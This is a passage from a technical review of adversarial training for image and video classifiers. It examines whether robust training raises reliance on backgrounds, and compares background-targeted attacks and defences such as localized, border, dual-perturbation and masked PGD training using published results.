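The $\ell_\infty$ counts are about what chance would produce. The $\ell_2$ counts are far from chance, but the ten networks share their training data and use only two designs, so they aren't ten independent trials. The gaps grew almost steadily with the training budget, which is better evidence for the effect.

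The ResNet-50 adversarially trained at the largest $\ell_2$ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. These losses are relative to each network's accuracy on same-class backgrounds, so the same drop in percentage points is a larger loss for a less accurate network. Adversarial training had lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.80% to 56.13%, or by about a quarter. For lower starting accuracy alone to double the relative loss, accuracy on same-class backgrounds would have had to fall by about half.

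Lower accuracy does not explain the greater effect of $\ell_2$ training either, because Moayeri and colleagues matched the budgets so that each $\ell_2$ network had an $\ell_\infty$ counterpart of similar accuracy. The counterpart of the ResNet-50 just mentioned scored 54.53% on ImageNet. The kind of budget, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, seems to matter, as the linear theory predicts.

In a wider version of ResNet-50, training with the largest $\ell_2$ budget made the absolute gap 50% bigger, but some $\ell_\infty$-trained versions had smaller gaps than the ordinary network. The theorem can't explain the smaller gaps, but the 2026 linear model of Wang, Pan and Wang might, because in that model ordinary training already uses spurious features.

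Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on ObjectNet, which contains unedited photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, and on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures with noise, blur and similar damage across the whole frame. Relative to their ImageNet accuracy, the robust networks did worse than ordinary ones on ObjectNet, but about equally well on ImageNet-C. This is consistent with robust networks relying more on familiar backgrounds. However, ObjectNet also varies the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so it provides weaker evidence about backgrounds than the pasted pictures do.

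In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each network on pictures whose backgrounds matched the class and another on pictures with random backgrounds. They then attacked each version on the kind of pictures it was fine-tuned on. Every network was more accurate when the backgrounds matched the class. This advantage was nearly always larger under attack, as was the advantage from the colours they added to CIFAR-10.

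### Noise on the object and noise on the background

Pasting creates unnatural pictures, so a test that leaves the scene in place is a useful check. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) built RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with the objects outlined. They added random noise at seven strengths to either the object alone or the background alone.

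Let $a_{\text{fg}}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)} .$$

The denominator of RFS is the largest accuracy gap possible at the network's average accuracy. Suppose a network scores 80% with noise on the background and 60% with noise on the object. Its average is 70%, so the largest possible gap is 60 points, and its actual gap of 20 points gives an RFS of 0.33. A second network scores 95% and 75%. Its gap is also 20 points, but its average is 85%, so the largest possible gap is 30 points and its RFS is 0.67. Without this correction, networks that withstand noise well would seem insensitive to its location.

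Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, far below that of ordinary ResNets. The results barely changed when Moayeri and colleagues rescaled the noise to have equal $\ell_2$ size on the object and the background, so the larger area of many backgrounds does not explain the low scores. These scores are low only relative to other networks, and across the models, noise on the object still did more harm on average than noise on the background.

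The effect of the training budget on RFS differed between the two RIVAL10 experiments. It was small in the first, but in the later tests of twenty networks, RFS fell as the $\ell_2$ budget grew. The later paper covers five budgets from 0.25 to 5, whereas the first lists robust networks with budgets of only 1 and 3, which may be too narrow a range to show a trend.

RFS also fell after $\ell_\infty$ training. But on Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes and marks the core region of each picture, a similar score fell after $\ell_2$ training but not consistently after $\ell_\infty$ training. The later paper conjectures that the number of classes explains the difference. With ten very different classes, turning a typical ship background into a typical deer background takes a large change, but with 1,000 classes, a small change may be enough to make a background fit some wrong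 class, so the background offers less protection against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker.

Noise has a weakness as a test of robust networks. Random noise hides fine texture first, and experiments by Itazuri and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely less on texture. Noise on the object might therefore hurt them less, which would lower their RFS even if they used the background no more than before. A test by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses no noise. When they painted the background plain grey and left the object untouched, accuracy fell most for the adversarially trained ResNets and for SimCLR, a network that learns its features without labels. Together with the background swaps, this makes it likely that the robust networks did use the background more.

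### How a tidy map can go with reliance on the background

The RIVAL10 study also compared Grad-CAM maps with the object outlines in the networks it tested with noise. On average, the maps overlapped the object about equally well in all the models, despite the large differences in RFS, and the robust ResNets' maps were among those that aligned well. Because both tests used the same networks and pictures, differences in design or data can't explain why their results conflict.

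The way the researchers computed the overlap may partly explain this. They kept only the cells of each map that were at least half as bright as the maximum. Suppose a map has 49 cells. The object fills ten of them, each contributing 10 points to the class score, and the background fills the other 39, each contributing 4. The threshold removes every background cell, so the remaining region matches the object exactly, even though the background contributed 156 of the 256 points, or 61%. The comparison misses evidence spread thinly over a large area, but replacing the whole background would remove all of that evidence.

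Gradient maps can mislead for a different reason. They show how the score responds to very small changes, and adversarial training makes a network less responsive to such changes. The remaining gradient tends to follow strong edges, which objects often have but clear skies lack. A region with zero gradient can still determine the label, as with the concert hall in the opening example of three regions.

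A network that relies more on the background is not necessarily more vulnerable to an off-object attack. If it relies on a robust cue, such as the colour of the sky, it could withstand a faint perturbation of the background better than an ordinary network and still do worse when the whole background is replaced. Neither the maps nor the swaps predict the outcome in a third case, where an attacker may choose any colours within a small area.

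Published maps can also highlight the background because of how researchers select them. *Generalist++* is a training framework in which copies of a network specialise in separate goals, such as ordinary accuracy and resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while a global network periodically averages their parameters. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) compare its Grad-CAM maps of CIFAR-10 images with those from other adversarially trained networks, using images that the other networks misclassified and theirs classified correctly. If another network's map highlights the sky instead of the aeroplane in one of these images, that is consistent with the reliance tests, but it doesn't show how often robust networks do this. Estimating that would require a random sample, including images that the other networks classified correctly.

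### Adversarial training on video

The most detailed video results come from the 2022 experiments of Kinfu and Vidal on UCF101. Their network, a 101-layer 3D ResNeXt, had learned from Kinetics-700 before they fine-tuned it. As described earlier, they found that PGD is strongest at a step of about 1.8 levels when the budget is 8. It would seem natural to train on this strongest attack, but doing so worked badly. Each column on the right gives accuracy under a whole-frame attack with the stated budget, always with the most damaging step size:

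| Training budget | Step size in training | No attack | 4 levels | 8 levels | 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% |
| 8 | 1.8 (strongest attack) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| 12 | 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% |
| Rising from 0 to 12 | Same as the budget | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |

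Training on the strongest attack (12 levels) reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 60 points and left the network less robust to 8-level attacks than training on either weaker attack. Against 12-level attacks, training at 8 levels did as well as training at 12 and preserved 30 more points of ordinary accuracy. However, training at 4 levels did worse than training at 8 against 8-level attacks. These results support a narrower claim than Kinfu and Vidal's conclusion that a training budget below the test budget gives a better defence.

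Raising the budget gradually gave the best robust accuracy in the table, but the network still failed on about 71% of clips at 8 levels. Its accuracy was also higher on the training videos than on new ones, by a margin that grew as the budget rose.

Another of their defences, a second network that cleans the clip before classification, reached 63.8% at 8 levels. But the attacker in that test did not attack the cleaning network, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table. An attacker who took the cleaning step into account might do considerably better.

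All these attacks could change any pixel in the frame. The resulting accuracies show how much robustness adversarial training adds, but not whether the network came to rely on the performer or the background.

### Training against an attack on the frame's edge

Kinfu and Vidal also tested a frame-border attack, which comes close to an off-object attack. It applies PGD only to the pixels along the edge of the frame, whereas the learned border from 2018 lay outside the frame.

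For this experiment they trained a network on four kinds of localised attack and picked more often the kinds that currently caused the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on 100 UCF101 videos, averaged over three settings of each attack:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Part of the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.6% | Not applicable |
| Border of the frame | 0.0% | 80.2% | Yes |
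| Rectangle at a random position | 7.0% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Frames chosen by saliency, one step | 0.0% | 74.4% | Yes |
| Flickering colour offset | 42.3% | 53.1% | No |

The border attack made the ordinary network misclassify every video, and adversarial training restored most of the accuracy. This is direct evidence that training can protect a video classifier against changes away from the centre of the picture. In this experiment, the training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered videos. By comparison, a network trained on whole-frame attacks with adaptively chosen budgets scored 54.5% on unaltered clips from the full test set.

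The protection may not extend far beyond the attacks used in training. The network gained just 11 points against flickering, the only tested attack absent from its training. Flickering covers the whole frame, so this result can't be used to judge how the network would handle an unfamiliar off-object attack, such as a logo or a perturbed wall behind the performer. The border is also only roughly off-object, because a performer close to the camera can reach the edge of the frame.

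It is also unclear how the training worked. The network may have learned to ignore the edge of the frame, or it may still use the edge but rely on features that the attack cannot easily disturb. Replacing each clip's border with one from an unrelated clip would help distinguish these explanations, since a network that ignores the edge should keep its predictions. Kinfu and Vidal did not measure where in the frame the network attends or how much it relies on the background.

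### Other work on robust video classifiers

Two earlier defences were also tested on more than one kind of attack. The first, MultiBN, is a form of adversarial training with separate normalisation layers for different kinds of attack and a learned module that selects among them. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) report that MultiBN outperformed existing adversarial training against several kinds of attack, including physically realizable ones, which someone could carry out in front of a camera. Kinfu and Vidal object that the attacks in those experiments were weak.

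The second defence trains the classifier together with an inserted block that restores damaged features. Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020), in *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, found that this defence improved robustness to added noise patterns, multiplicative changes and physically realizable attacks, and that defences designed for images may fail on video. Physically realizable attacks may or may not cover the performer, so robustness to them as a category doesn't establish robustness to perturbations confined to the background.

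The attention measurements described earlier for A-ART and for the temporal adversarial augmentation of Duan and colleagues (2023) compare whole frames, so neither would detect attention moving from the violinist to the wall behind in the same frame.

Current video classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In VCR-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, mean robust accuracy under attacks on the whole frame ranged from 10.84% to 40.38% across 19 models. The benchmark also covers ten defences, all of which process the input before it reaches the classifier. None of them is adversarial training, so the benchmark can't show whether that training would raise these figures or affect the classifiers' use of scenery.

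A limited search found no study that measures background reliance in an adversarially trained video classifier. The HAT swaps could measure it, since they run on any classifier with the Kinetics labels. The ImageNet results give reason to suspect that $\ell_2$ training increases a video classifier's reliance on the background, but they don't establish it.

Motion could make an adversarially trained network rely either more or less on the scenery. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 levels, an attacker can shift the colour of a static wall by 8 levels, but can shift the difference between two successive frames by 16, by raising a pixel in one frame and lowering it in the next. Slow or low-contrast movement is therefore easier to disguise than the wall, and adversarial training might push the network away from it and towards the scenery. But a violin bow crossing a dark background can change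 a pixel by 100 levels between frames. Such movement should survive the attack and give the network robust evidence about the performer that no still image contains.

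## Training methods that target the background

Researchers can limit adversarial training to perturbations of the background. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) found that this made image networks rely less on the background, whereas ordinary adversarial training often makes them rely on it more. Two earlier methods for still images improved resistance to attacks, but their developers did not measure reliance on the background. In the closest video experiment, training a classifier against attacks on the border of the frame protected it from those attacks but from few others.

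### Attacking and training outside the object

The idea goes back to *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, a 2019 workshop paper by Rothberg, Chen and colleagues. Their attack uses a detection network to draw a box around the object, then uses PGD to change only the pixels outside the box. On nine photographs, this lowered Inception v3's mean confidence in the correct class from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was never among the network's ten most likely labels afterwards. The network had already mistaken one of the nine, a kite, for an umbrella before the attack. The attack changed 49% of the pixels on average. For a photograph of a hammer, it changed only 15.5%, but confidence still fell from 0.93 to 0.0004.

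The boxes were imperfect, so a few changed pixels lay on the objects, and these could have contributed a good deal to the attack's success. With nine images and no stated budget outside the box, the test shows that such attacks can work but not how often.

For training, Rothberg and colleagues used no boxes. They left the middle of each image alone and attacked the rest, which is cheaper than finding the true background:

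1. PGD computes a perturbation for each image in a batch.
2. A matrix holds the budget $\epsilon$ for the outer pixels and zero for the middle ones. The algorithm clips each perturbed image to these limits.
3. The network trains on the clipped images.

The published algorithm restricts the perturbation to the outer pixels only after PGD has finished. It therefore optimises a perturbation for the whole image and then throws away the middle, which gives a weaker attack than masking at every step.

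They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon=0.3$ and 100 steps per attack. The results are losses, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | Whole-image attack | Attack on outer pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.041 | 68.19 | 61.80 |
| MNIST | Whole-image attacks | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | Outer pixels only | 0.040 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
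| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.214 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole-image attacks | 0.405 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outer pixels only | 0.211 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

Localized training lowered the loss on unaltered images by 4.35% on MNIST and 1.63% on CIFAR-10, while whole-image training raised it by 40% and 89%. The reductions could be due to chance, because they are small and each result comes from a single network. Rothberg and colleagues report accuracy only for the ordinary networks. The background attack reduced it from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10.

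Localized training also protected the MNIST network against whole-image attacks, but hardly helped the CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST network probably benefited because convolutional filters learned at the edge also act in the middle. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a filter that removes grey noise would protect the digit as well. The CIFAR-10 result fits the linear theory, in which training against background attacks leaves the core feature exposed. Like the border experiment by Kinfu and Vidal, these results do not show that the networks stopped using the outer pixels.

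### Border training on video

Lo and Patel trained video classifiers on one kind of attack at a time in 2020, and one of these attacks changed only the border. They used a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101, with 40 frames per clip. The border was ten pixels wide and could take any colours. It covered about a third of each 112-pixel frame, so it probably touched some performers. The rectangles measured 30 by 30 pixels, could also take any colours, and lay at random positions. The table gives accuracy:

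| Training attack | No attack | Border | Rectangle | Whole frame, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Border | 84.6% | 80.5% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Rectangle | 82.6% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 12.5% |
| Whole frame, 4 levels | 78.6% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 49.0% |

Training on faint whole-frame changes did not protect the network against a strong border. Training on borders did, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered videos less, but it left the network almost defenceless against rectangles. Training on rectangles protected against borders much better than training on borders protected against rectangles. Because the rectangles varied in position, the network may have learned to discount strong, clashing colours anywhere in the frame, rather than only in one place as with the fixed border. All the attacks ran for only five steps, so a longer search might considerably lower the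 highest accuracies under attack.

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) got better results against borders from whole-frame training than Lo and Patel did. On UCF101, whole-frame training raised a 3D ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.11% to 35.38% under a PGD border attack and from 1.10% to 24.40% under adversarial framing. The network scored 42.53% on unaltered clips. Wang and Liu's borders may have been narrower or fainter than Lo and Patel's, which could explain the disagreement.

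### Larger changes in the background

Someone looking at a photograph may overlook a visible change in the background that would be obvious on the object. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020), Tong, Guo and colleagues built an attack on still images around this. It has a small budget $\epsilon_F$ for the object and a larger one, $\epsilon_B$, for the background. With $M$ equal to 1 on the background, the attack solves

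$$\max_\delta\;L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)+\lambda S(X+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|(1-M)\odot\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_F,\;\;\|M\odot\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_B .$$

The term $S$ is the share of a viewer's gaze that a separate network predicts will fall on the object. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the altered background inconspicuous. Each step splits the perturbation into its object and background parts, updates each with its own step size, projects each back to its own budget, and adds the two together.

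The defence trains on these attacks with $\lambda=0$. For the main test, Tong and colleagues used a ResNet-34, ten ImageNet classes and $\ell_2$ budgets of 2 on the object and 20 on the background. If each region fills half of a 224×224-pixel image and the change is spread evenly, these budgets let each colour value change by about 2 grey levels on the object and about 19 on the background. The attack took 50 steps in training and 100 in testing.

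At these budgets, a network trained on ordinary PGD with a budget of 2 had less than 10% accuracy. Dual-perturbation training raised accuracy by up to 40 points over such networks. It also did better against ordinary PGD, by up to 20 points at budgets above 3, and lost little accuracy on unaltered images. Small differences mean little because the test set contained only 100 images, but these differences are large.

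The comparison does not isolate the benefit of separating object from background. A dual perturbation can have a total length of $\sqrt{2^2+20^2}\approx20.1$, about ten times the budget used to train the comparison network. A network trained on whole-image attacks with a budget between 2 and 20 would be a fairer baseline and might have closed part of the gap.

Tong and colleagues infer that their network depends less on the background from its gradient maps, which have sharper object edges and less noise elsewhere. But the RIVAL10 experiments showed that a network with a clean map can still rely heavily on the background. The linear model gives a better reason to expect less reliance. In that model, training drops a cue if its correlation is below a threshold. For scenery whose brightness varies by 50 levels, raising the background budget from 8 to 20 levels raises this threshold from about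 0.13 to 0.32, ignoring the small budget on the object. Nobody has tested this prediction by swapping the backgrounds in the inputs to a network trained this way.

### Removing the background before classification

A more drastic defence is to paint the background black before the classifier receives the image. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues tested this in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) on two sets of still images. (Their "attention masks" are outlines of the object, not self-attention weights.) One set contained everyday objects cropped from the COCO collection, with that collection's own outlines. The other contained German traffic signs, which a simple colour-based method separated from their surroundings. The classifier was VGG-19, and the test attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 8 levels.

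| Training | Input | Objects, no attack | Objects, PGD | Signs, no attack | Signs, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full image | 79.46% | 2.28% | 98.04% | 18.69% |
| Ordinary | Object only | 81.64% | 3.01% | 98.04% | 38.38% |
| Adversarial | Full image | 61.51% | 30.80% | 89.54% | 55.25% |
| Adversarial | Object only | 72.92% | 53.62% | 91.20% | 64.57% |

Masking improved accuracy under attack in every comparison, by up to 23 points, without reducing ordinary accuracy. But attacks on masked networks could change only the object, while attacks on ordinary networks could change every pixel. Limiting attacks to the object for both networks would show whether the masked classifier is better at resisting changes or just has fewer pixels open to attack.

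The number of pixels removed can't explain the whole pattern. Masking removed about 44% of the pixels from the object pictures and 75% from the signs, so the signs should have gained more. They did after ordinary training, but after adversarial training the objects gained more than twice as much as the signs. The outline may also have helped, because a black surround gives the classifier the object's exact silhouette, which the attacker could not alter.

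*Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) also found that classifiers were more accurate and more robust when they received a smaller area around the object. Robustness improved when the full image was reduced to a box around the object, and again when the box was reduced to the object's outline, including under five-step PGD. On ObjectNet photographs, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points when the classifier received only the contents of hand-drawn boxes. Enlarging the box to the full input size also makes the object bigger, so the gain does not come only from removing clutter.

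Training on cropped objects may not help if the test images are uncropped. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports no gain in robustness from training on boxes and testing on full images. But only some of the training images had boxes, so the network also had far less data.

### Attacks on the part that finds the object

The masking results assume that the outline is correct even under attack, and Vaishnavi and colleagues accordingly call them an upper bound. In a working system, a segmentation network $G$ would have to draw the outline from the altered image. If $G$ returns 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the attacker's problem becomes

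$$\max_\delta\;L\big(f_\theta\big(G(X+\delta)\odot(X+\delta)\big),y\big).$$

Masking stops background pixels from reaching the classifier directly, but they can still change $G$. An attacker who perturbs the wall behind a violinist might make the segmenter erase the violinist's arm or keep a patch of the wall. Tong and colleagues raise this objection to masking. Their own method uses masks only in training, so an attacker has no segmenter to fool at prediction time. Localized training and border training have the same advantage.

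The segmenter can be made robust, but *SegPGD* (2022) reports that fooling a segmentation network can take more than 100 attack steps, which makes adversarial training slower than for a classifier. Robustness is also hard to measure. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) warns that the robustness of ROCK, which segments an object's parts and then judges the class from them, may be overestimated because one of its steps is not differentiable. PGD needs gradients, so a non-differentiable step or a hard-edged mask can make it fail even when a successful perturbation exists.

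### Direct measurements of reliance

Heo and colleagues trained networks with PGD confined to regions that people had marked as irrelevant. Their objective keeps the ordinary loss and adds the loss under attack:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[L\big(f_\theta(X_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}L\big(f_\theta(X_n+M_n\odot\delta),y_n\big)\Big],$$

where $M_n$ marks the irrelevant pixels of image $n$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the attack. They compared this with adding random noise to the same regions and with a penalty on the gradient there.

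In one dataset of healthy and diseased leaves, ordinary networks rely on the nutrient solution behind the leaves. To measure this, Heo and colleagues replaced the background of the test images with a single average colour. On a six-class part of Salient ImageNet, they used a sensitivity score similar to the one from the RIVAL10 experiments, in which a higher score means less dependence on irrelevant regions.

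| Training | Leaves, mean accuracy | Leaves, worse class | Salient ImageNet, accuracy | Salient ImageNet, sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 54.8% | 96.4% | 47.9 |
| Random noise | 76.3% | 64.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gradient penalty | 72.4% | 68.2% | 88.3% | 52.5 |
| Masked PGD | 79.8% | 78.5% | 93.8% | 58.7 |
| Masked PGD and gradient penalty | 79.4% | 76.7% | 94.6% | 65.0 |

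Masked PGD raised accuracy on the worse class of leaves by 24 points. On Salient ImageNet, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the sensitivity score by 11. These figures are averages over three runs, but the experiments included no comparison with whole-image adversarial training on the same data and no attack at test time.

The method worked less well where the irrelevant region was large and every pixel in it indicated the label. In one test, half of each image was a handwritten digit and the other half was a colour that matched the label in training but not in testing. Ordinary training scored 15.1%, masked PGD 67.6%, the gradient penalty 72.5%, and masked PGD combined with the gradient penalty 96.9%.

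Heo and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a linear model. It has $D$ irrelevant features that each equal the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise on the irrelevant features, the weight on the relevant feature is

$$w=\frac{K}{K+D}.$$

With $K=100$, this is 0.99 for one irrelevant feature and 0.01 for 10,000. The model averages the irrelevant features, so independent noise on them cancels out. A worst-case attack moves them all in the same direction, so the changes do not cancel, which is a reason to prefer PGD to random noise. In a deep network, however, PGD may fail to find the worst case. Video backgrounds are hard for this method because they often fill most of the frame and repeat in every frame.

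### Lost context and the need for masks

| Method | Use of the background | Mask in training | Mask at prediction | Test attack | Evidence on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized training | Discouraged outside a fixed centre | No | No | 100 steps, budget 0.3 | None |
| Border training, video | Discouraged at the border | No | No | 5 steps, any colours | None |
| Dual-perturbation training | Discouraged if a large change can disturb it | Yes | No | 100 steps, $\ell_2$ | Gradient pictures |
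| Masking the input | Removed | Yes | Yes | 10 steps, 8 levels, object only | None needed if the mask is right |
| Masked PGD | Discouraged in marked regions | Yes | No | None | Background replaced, noise added |

Masking removes useful context along with misleading context. This doesn't hurt recognition of traffic signs, which people design to be recognisable alone, but it makes actions much harder to recognise. On the people-only clips from Kinetics, accuracy without an attack fell by half. The training methods let a network keep using background cues that the attack doesn't disrupt, which helps on unattacked clips but leaves some background bias.

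If a badly chosen mask marks only the violinist's body as the object, masking the input deletes the violin, whereas masked PGD would leave the violin in the clip but train the network to rely on it less.

### What changes with a clip

No published work seems to have trained a video classifier against perturbations confined to the background by a mask that follows the performer. The masks need not be a large obstacle, because a researcher can compute them once and reuse them in every pass through the data. A defence that masks its input, by contrast, must segment every new clip, and segmentation errors that change from frame to frame would make the outline flicker, which a video classifier could mistake for movement.

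Localized training uses a fixed centre to approximate the performer's position, which works poorly when the performer crosses the frame. In an October 2026 ablation on current video models, *Across Viewpoints and Time* found that a patch optimised along the recorded paths of objects was substantially more effective than one optimised at a fixed position in the centre. Training against stationary patches may therefore leave a classifier vulnerable to moving ones, such as a logo on a passing bus.

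The computation needed for the attack is harder to avoid. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network for the whole clip, and the mask saves almost no computation because it is applied only after the gradient has been computed. According to *SegPGD*, adversarial training of image classifiers takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. For still images, *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) avoids the attack by using the object's box or outline to set the direction of the perturbation.

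For video, Wang and colleagues replaced the multi-step attack with a single-step one. Their method, VFAT-WS, also blurs each frame, adds fine detail from a frame several positions away, and trains the network to give consistent predictions under weak and strong versions of this change. On UCF101, it trained a 3D ResNet-18 in 40 minutes, compared with 102 for multi-step PGD, and raised accuracy under a strong 10-level attack from 30.44% to 35.71%. Some of their other figures need caution, because their PGD-trained Video Swin scored 40.22% on unaltered clips but 43.74% under a 10-level PGD attack, which should not be possible if the conditions were the same.

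This shortcut might make the classifier rely more on the background. If the camera is still, fine detail from another frame lines up with a wall but not with a moving arm, so training would disturb the performer more than the background. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

*ALBAR* (2025) aims to reduce background bias and bias from the performer's still appearance in video classifiers. It reports leading results on tests that replace the background or remove all motion, but these tests measure bias, not resistance to optimised perturbations. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains an image classifier to recognise signs while two masks cover parts of the picture. The masks cover possible patch locations, on or off the sign, so the method needs no outline of the object. A video version could remove a corner logo by masking the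 same place in every frame, but it would not remove a perturbation spread thinly over the whole background.
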